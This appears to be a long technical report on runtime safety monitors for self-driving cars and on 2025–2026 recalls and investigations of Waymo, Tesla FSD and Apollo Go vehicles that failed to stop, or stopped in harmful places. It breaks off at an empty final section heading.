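The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent. The detection rate probably overstates how well the monitor works, because the failures and the alarms have nearly the same definition. In both misses, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else. The rule would have failed in Tempe for the same reason, since Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A rule that flagged repeated changes of class could have raised an alarm there several seconds before impact.

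### Leaving the operational design domain

A monitor can check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for, without looking for perception errors. Location, road type and speed are fairly easy to compare with fixed limits. Ferreira and Fallahi describe monitors that detect when the car is approaching a limit and switch it to more cautious driving before it reaches that limit.

Bad weather and poor visibility are harder to detect because they impair the sensors the car uses to detect them. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images but could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. Tesla's poor-visibility detector has the same problem. An operating-domain check would also miss the coned-off lane unless the car could recognise roadworks.

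### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, as in the earlier example of false stops, that 1 scene in 10,000 is beyond the car's abilities, but that the monitor catches 95 per cent of these scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is:

share real = π × d / [π × d + (1 − π) × f]

Here π is the share of scenes beyond the car's ability, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In a million scenes, the monitor detects 95 of the 100 that are beyond the car's ability and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are real. Cutting false alarms would increase that percentage far more than raising the detection rate to 100 per cent, which would add only five real alarms.

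One way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. The table compares a single check with a rule that needs three consecutive alarms. If errors are unrelated, an error in one check doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. If they are related, the example assumes that each later check repeats a false alarm 80 per cent of the time and a real one 99 per cent of the time.

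| Rule | Hard scenes caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Three in a row, unrelated errors | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| Three in a row, related errors | 93 | 6,399 | 1.4% |

Checks a tenth of a second apart use almost the same image, so whatever caused the first false alarm is usually still there. Repeating the check therefore removes brief errors much better than steady misreadings. *LSRE* (2025) reports that filtering alarms over time cut false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, which still leaves about 18 seconds of false alarms.

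The effect of rarity also appears in real data. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, markings were hard to perceive in 13 per cent of seconds, and only 30 per cent of the display's "not detected" reports were right. If markings were hard to perceive in only 1 per cent of seconds and the display worked equally well, about 3 per cent of those reports would be right.

Tests with many dangerous scenes make monitors look better than they would on ordinary roads. Xiong and colleagues set their monitor to catch half of all collisions. In a simulator where about half the cases led to a collision, 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. On recordings of real driving, 46.5 to 63.1 per cent were correct, depending on the planner.

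An alarm can also be correct without justifying a stop. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much braking, swerving or lost speed each perception error would cause. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for danger. For example, a phantom object far off to the side may not affect the car.

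### Checking again while slowing down

A monitor has to raise its alarm early enough for the car to act. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested whether a model could predict when driver assistance would disengage. The model detected 33 per cent of 308 disengagements, and only 20 per cent at least a second ahead, with false alarms in 2.3 per cent of ordinary driving windows. The median warning for detected disengagements was one second, while a gentle stop from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds.

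Even that may overstate how much warning a driverless car would get. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of everyday driving to test models that predict when drivers will take over from driver assistance. The models detected the start of a takeover mainly from the driver's inputs, such as steering and pedals. Without those inputs, and with only data from before the takeover began, every model did little better than guessing. Takeovers are an imperfect substitute for perception failures, though, because drivers also take over for ordinary reasons such as leaving the freeway.

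Slowing down at the first alarm gives the monitor more time to check it. Braking from 108 to 72 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds and about 63 metres, and a full stop from there takes another 50 metres. Because this braking is also the first part of a full stop, the monitor can use those 2.5 seconds without adding to the stopping distance. If the alarm proves false and the car accelerates back at 2 metres per second squared, it loses just over a second.

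The extra time also makes the checks less alike, because the car sees the scene from closer and from a new angle. A shadow that resembled a barrier at 100 metres may be clearly flat at 40. But as the car approaches a closed lane, the software sees the wrong lines more clearly. Slowing 9,999 times in a million scenes would also annoy passengers and increase the risk of rear-end crashes. How strong an alarm must be before the car stops completely depends on the monitor and on the consequences of stopping unnecessarily or failing to stop when needed.

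### A simple checker that can overrule the car

Most of these monitors are statistical, and many are neural networks themselves. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs a complex system that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex system drives, while the simple one checks each action and takes over if the action would be unsafe.

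*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies this design to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, while a separate checker groups lidar points into objects by their geometry, without classifying them. If the learned system has missed an obstacle and a collision threatens, the checker ends the trip and stops the car.

Engineers can prove which obstacles the checker will find. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition for an obstacle of height y at distance x:

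y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Rearranging gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain, x = (y − b)/k, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the checker is certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high at 50 metres. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared could travel safely at up to √(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. For something 0.25 metres high, perhaps a person lying on the road, the distance falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 39 km/h.

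Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, to mimic a learned system that had missed a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a checker and stopped every time with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the original checker stopped the car needlessly and completed one run in ten. A newer version, which uses the learned system's lane estimate to judge whether an obstacle is in the way, completed seven in ten.

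The main objection to the design is that the checker needs perception too. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the newer version also relies on a correct lane estimate. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with a wrong lane estimate is unsafe anyway, just as it would be with broken brakes. That reply is reasonable on ordinary roads, but in an edge case the lane estimate may be what has failed.

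They also calculate what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the checker. The risk is then:

- without a checker: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with the original checker: f₁
- with the checker that uses lane estimates: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

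With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Sharing the lane estimate prevents many false stops but gives up half of the checker's benefit when both parts fail.

The design suits hazards like the Mountain View barrier, which was solid, stationary and directly ahead. It would not detect shallow floodwater or interpret an officer's signal. In the coned-off lane, it could stop the car for a cone or a parked work truck in its path, but it would not stop a car passing between widely spaced cones. Proving that an algorithm detects solid objects above a certain height is much easier than writing a simple, verifiable rule for when a lane is closed.

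## Recalls and investigations of cars that drove on when they should have stopped

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A better detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard.

Recall filings and federal investigations from 2025 and 2026 cover several more cars that drove on when they should have stopped. In some cases, the software failed to recognise or interpret the hazard. In others, it recognised the hazard but gave something else higher priority. One case was a failure of memory, in which a car stopped for a police officer and then moved off when traffic hid the officer.

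| Case | What the software detected | What the car did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road (Waymo) | Possibly impassable water | Slowed and drove on | Judgement |
| School buses (Waymo) | A stopped bus that the car seemed to be blocking | Stopped or slowed, then moved off | Judgement |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix (Waymo) | No closure | Drove past the signs | Recognition |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area (Waymo) | Unclear | Drove between the cones | Recognition, judgement or both |
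| Gates and chains (Waymo) | Unclear | Hit them | Recognition or judgement |
| Officer directing traffic (Waymo) | A signal to stop, then an apparently clear junction | Stopped, moved off and collided | Memory |
| Glare, fog and dust (Tesla) | No loss of visibility, or a loss detected too late | Drove on without a timely warning | Recognition |

Each type of failure needs a different repair. In a recognition failure, the estimated danger s is too low, so engineers have to improve perception. In a judgement failure, s may be accurate, but the safe-stop threshold t is too high or another goal overrides it. In a memory failure, s is right at first but drops while the danger is still there.

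A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the NHTSA and provide a remedy. The standard report is called a Part 573 report, after the regulation that requires it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns all the cars it recalls, so it can apply the remedy itself, usually as a software update. It has sometimes finished the update before filing the report.

### Floodwater and school buses

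The flooded road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), and the water was impassable. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, and slowing first gives the software more time to check a doubtful hazard. But a closer look may not show how deep the water is, and a car that still can't rule out deep water when it reaches the edge should not drive in.

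As a first remedy, on the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits applied to all 3,791 vehicles but did not change how the cars respond to water. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

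The early limits may have been too narrow. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A driver who stops for a school bus must wait until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and pulls in its stop arm. Some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, drove on before then. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this error until Waymo changed a separate part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received that change in mid-September 2025. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking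 it, and the car drove on to clear the bus's path.

The conclusion was wrong, since a bus letting children on or off is not trying to leave. Waymo changed the ranking so that staying still for a school bus comes before getting out of another vehicle's way. This should be more robust than correcting only the prediction, because it still works when the prediction is wrong. Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 police citations related to the error and no collisions.

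### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software update. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and The Robot Report wrote that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. On 6 November 2026, the NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

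Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period after it lasted almost a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The real numbers are not public because the NHTSA withheld the total in its published filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo's figure is also weak evidence, because police don't issue a citation for every violation and schools close for the summer.

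At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB's preliminary account suggests that stopping was correct and the remote worker's answer was wrong. Changing how the software ranks its goals would not prevent that kind of error.

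### Freeway closures before and after the June fix

The freeway recalls most resemble the case of the coned-off lane. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers all 13 cases.

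The Phoenix entries were failures of recognition. Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It had given the same causes in a version dated 17 June. Waymo did not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven entries each cause explained.

A simple planner shows how the second cause could work. Many planners add up penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard in the open lane carries a penalty of 6 and driving between cones a penalty of 4. The car then enters the closed lane even though it has recognised the cones. Raising the cone penalty to 20 would keep it out, but might also prevent it from crossing a row of cones when an officer waves it through.

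Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights and that the car sped up. His account fits Waymo's own description of cars driving "at speed" in these zones, though it can't show what the software detected.

The June update addressed both causes. It helped the car recognize construction zones better and ranked them higher against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be inside one, which should limit the harm if it recognizes the zone late. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures in advance and expanded remote assistance for cars that have already entered one. The company installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

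The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives Waymo's reported count as eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), but the three cars on 9 November still entered lanes that cones marked as closed. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. It was still working on the remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 entries.

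The June fix clearly did not solve the problem. Known entries continued at nearly the same pace, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its fleet grew, and it added freeway service in Austin in September.

The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, so the software may have misread far fewer than 24 separate scenes. One misread closure can also put several cars among road workers on the same night, unless Waymo keeps the others away after the first car's error.

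The cause is also unclear in an older recall. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Waymo finished installing the fix in December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025. It wrote that the update had significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no figures.

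### An officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction when one signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped fully at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which draws on the recall papers. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

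The car recognised the officer and followed the instruction, but wrongly treated it as over when the officer disappeared from view. Uber's software made a related error in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

An instruction to stop normally outlasts a brief loss of sight. Suppose that officers direct traffic at a junction for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to finish at any moment. The chance that an officer is still in charge after being hidden for t seconds is:

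P(still directing traffic) = e^(−t/1200)

After 10 seconds, that is more than 99 per cent. Software that considers only the current camera image can't make this calculation because it keeps no record of the officer. But a car that never drops an instruction could make a false stop, waiting at the line long after the officer has left. It needs a rule for when to drop the instruction, such as when the officer waves or when it has a clear view of where the officer stood.

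Waymo filed this recall, 26E087, on the same day as the second freeway recall. It had already finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the update was meant to help the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency staff. It did not say publicly how long a car now keeps an instruction in memory.

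### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system. When Tesla moved away from radar, it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view, so the car could warn its driver. The NHTSA is investigating whether that software works. In these conditions, a car can miss a hazard and also fail to detect that its cameras are no longer reliable.

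NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

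Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim.

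NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. The analysis (EA26002) covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA wrote that its concern applies to both the original and updated versions of Tesla's detection software, and that it would examine six more recent incidents. The agency did not know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The investigation was then still open, and the agency had not concluded that the cars were defective. The agency asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Both the change and the statement could affect whether a driver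 is ready to take over, even when the software detects the problem in time.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real hazards. If Tesla made the detector less sensitive to avoid annoying drivers, there would be fewer false alarms, but some warnings would come late. The published documents do not show whether Tesla did this.

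### California's freeway ban and other limits on where cars drive

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The department noted that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

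It cited two incidents. In one, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The patrol cars were holding back all the freeway traffic so that debris could be cleared, which is called a traffic break. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. It is unclear whether the software failed to recognise the traffic break or recognised it and tried to pass anyway.

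Public accounts give different dates. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a department spokesperson dated the construction-zone incident to 5 November and the traffic break to the next day. Waymo's recall report puts three closed-lane entries on 9 November. These may be separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. The difference matters because the cars near Burlingame could have entered before or after the 6 November update.

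Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets and had not restored them by 30 November. California will lift its ban only when Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company continues to test on freeways with human specialists behind the wheel, and its robotaxis still carry passengers on surface streets.

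Such limits narrow the operational design domain, and they can work even when the car can't recognise the hazard. A car has to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it, but it can avoid freeways by using a stored map, which identifies them reliably. The flooding limits similarly use the weather and the map to keep cars away from roads that might flood.

Restricting where cars can drive also prevents many trips they could have made safely. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the routes, length and cost of rides. A narrower restriction prevents fewer safe trips but depends on good information. Waymo can plan around roadworks that a road authority has announced, but not around a lane that police close after a crash. Flood restrictions can likewise miss a street where a blocked drain causes water to collect.

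These limits also do not improve the software. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix entries in April, after the Bay Area entries in May, and again in November. Each pause removed the immediate danger, but the first two ended before Waymo had a fix that kept its cars out of closed lanes.

### What the filings leave out

NHTSA publishes recall reports, but the manufacturers write them. In Waymo's reports on flooding, freeway closures and school buses, the field for the cause of the defect is blank. In its report on gates and chains, the field is marked "not reported". Some of the explanation appears elsewhere in the reports, and the school-bus report is fairly informative. But outsiders can't check the company's account against the cars' logs.

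The reports also contain little technical detail. For the Bay Area closures, Waymo did not publish the cars' speeds, the spacing of the cones, the distance at which the software first detected them, or whether a runtime monitor raised an alarm. The NTSB's reports on Mountain View and Tempe include this kind of information. Without it, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the cars needed better recognition, a different ranking of hazards or an earlier decision.

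The most important missing number is how many closures the cars handled correctly:

failure rate = closures entered / closures encountered

If Waymo's cars met 1,100 freeway closures between 1 October and 9 November, 11 entries would be a failure rate of 1 per cent, but if they met 110,000, the rate would be 0.01 per cent. Waymo's overall crash rates don't show how often its cars fail at closures, because they cover all kinds of driving.

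Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. If every entry carried the same independent chance of a collision, this record would be compatible with a chance as high as 24 per cent per entry. The true uncertainty is larger because the entries were clustered, and cars that enter the same closure on the same night face much the same conditions.

The count of failures may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Waymo has closer access to its cars because it runs the fleet itself, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not flag the event for review.

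In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for much of the information missing from the recall reports, including the alarm thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed hazards and correctly ignored scenes. It also asked how much time passes between a visibility problem coming into view, its detection and the alert. Outsiders could use those counts to calculate the missed-hazard and false-stop rates, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

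## Records of driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place

A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will stay out of closed lanes and floodwater, but it may also block a junction or an ambulance. Few such stops end in a crash that federal investigators would examine, so the evidence comes mostly from company filings, testimony by city officials and news reports.

### The San Francisco power cut

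On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits at the junction until someone answers.

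Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions in already disorderly traffic. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back to depots.

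Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that counted as "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. The Commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

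In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car.

The count of 1,593 is a poor measure of how much the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo pointed out that it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, at most 23 per cent of the crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. But the count also leaves out shorter stops and does not show how long the longer ones lasted. Since each counted stop lasted at least two minutes, together they lasted more than 53 hours. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed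 traffic.

### Why the answers came too late

In March 2026 Waymo said it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help:

staff busy on average = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

A team that easily handles requests for help from one car at a time can fail when a single event makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 3,000 requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all keeps 25 people busy. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars request help every five minutes, those cars alone need 80 people, and a team sized for the usual load falls behind. The backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but by the time it stops growing, many cars are standing still.

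Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In comments published by Fortune, he called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo told the city that it had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely.

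Waymo's later changes partly support Koopman's reading. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company also says it can bring in more staff during major incidents, although it gave supervisors no numbers. An earlier suspension would probably have helped too, since the cars could have driven to their depots while remote staff still had time to answer their requests.

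But Waymo also changed its cars so that they request confirmation less often in regions it has marked as having lost power. The company said it had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to a larger fleet. The cars' design therefore also contributed to the jam, because they were requesting confirmation for a manoeuvre they could usually complete without help. Reducing the checks means fewer needless stops, but it also gives people less chance to catch a car that has misread a junction.

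Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises a problem that extra staff would not solve. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also asks what would happen if the cars lost their wireless connection altogether. The power cut knocked out some cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

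The jam is also relevant to Smith's view that a driving system arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if the car pauses in traffic to wait for an answer where a human driver would not pause.

### Ambulances, fire engines and police

SFCTA reported that at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services during the power cut. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions only the two cars that first responders moved by hand, and the company wrote that it could not speculate about the responders' experience.

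On 1 March 2026, a stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. None of the accounts establishes how much time the ambulance lost or whether the delay affected a patient.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) include the Austin case in a table of 11 incidents. They argue that a minimal-risk stop reduces the car's own chance of a collision but relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. An ambulance cannot do that when the car is blocking its way.

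The argument is sound, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about six of the 11 entries describe driverless cars that stopped and obstructed other people. Among the others, one concerns a food-delivery robot, another a car driving at night without headlights, and another cars that failed to stop and drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Five of the 11 entries come from one hearing of the California State Assembly. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently.

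Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said that Waymos now frequently block access to fire stations and that "their default is to freeze", according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. William White of the Austin police said the cars often fail to respond to officers' hand signals. The same article reports that officers can talk to Waymo's remote staff through the car, but that San Francisco police complained to federal regulators about having to put their heads inside to do it.

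Tandon and colleagues want cars to follow such signals and spoken instructions instead of standing still. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. However, it did so only under controlled conditions and with a fixed set of gestures. Smoke, darkness or a gesture meant for another driver would make the task harder.

Responders still have to move some of the cars themselves. In August 2025, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in Redwood City could not get past traffic slowed by a roadside fire, even with remote assistance. A Highway Patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). The article counts at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a car. Carroll told the hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo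 replied that responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it tries to limit how often they need to.

A California law now requires driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor was seeking fines for companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

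### Poor places to stop in a storm

During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Police moved some of them. Stopping may well have been right, but the cars stopped in bad places. Tandon and colleagues date the storm to 2024, but the local news report they cite is from 2025.

On 18 November 2026, one Waymo stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk in San Francisco and another stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo paused its service in the city at about 11 a.m. It had tightened its weather limits after one of its cars drove into deep water in April. The tighter limits may have made the cars more cautious, but neither Waymo nor the news reports establish that.

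Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). An early pause lets the company park its cars while the roads are still dry and the staff are not busy. But it also cancels trips the cars could have made safely, and works only for events people can forecast.

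### When a whole fleet stops at once

The largest similar case outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said it affected at least 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure". TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

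Some cars stood on the Third Ring Expressway for more than 30 minutes, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Passengers there said that the app still showed their trips as normal and that they could not reach customer service. Experts suspected that the cars had lost their communication links to remote staff. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities thought the cars had probably carried out a minimal-risk response. If so, each car may have worked as designed, even though together they blocked major roads. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to a Semafor newsletter quoted in a reader's comment on the journalist Marc Gunther's site.

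Smaller groups of cars have stopped together in San Francisco. Ten Cruise cars halted in the North Beach neighbourhood in August 2023, the day after regulators let the company expand, according to *California Today* (2023). On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

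| Event | Cars | Reported duration | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Beach, August 2023 (Cruise) | 10 | 15 minutes | Not given |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 (Waymo) | 829 in the area, not all stuck | At least 2 minutes for each of 1,593 stops | Backlog of requests |
| Wuhan, March 2026 (Apollo Go) | At least 100 | More than 30 minutes for some | System failure |
| Presidio, July 2026 (Waymo) | Dozens | Not given | Heavy traffic after fireworks |

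Stops like these do more harm when they happen at the same time than when they are spread over a year. A driver can usually get around one stationary car, but seven on the same street may block it. The cars also need the same remote staff and tow trucks at once. A safety assessment of one car at a time would miss both effects.

### Rear-end crashes after unexpected stops

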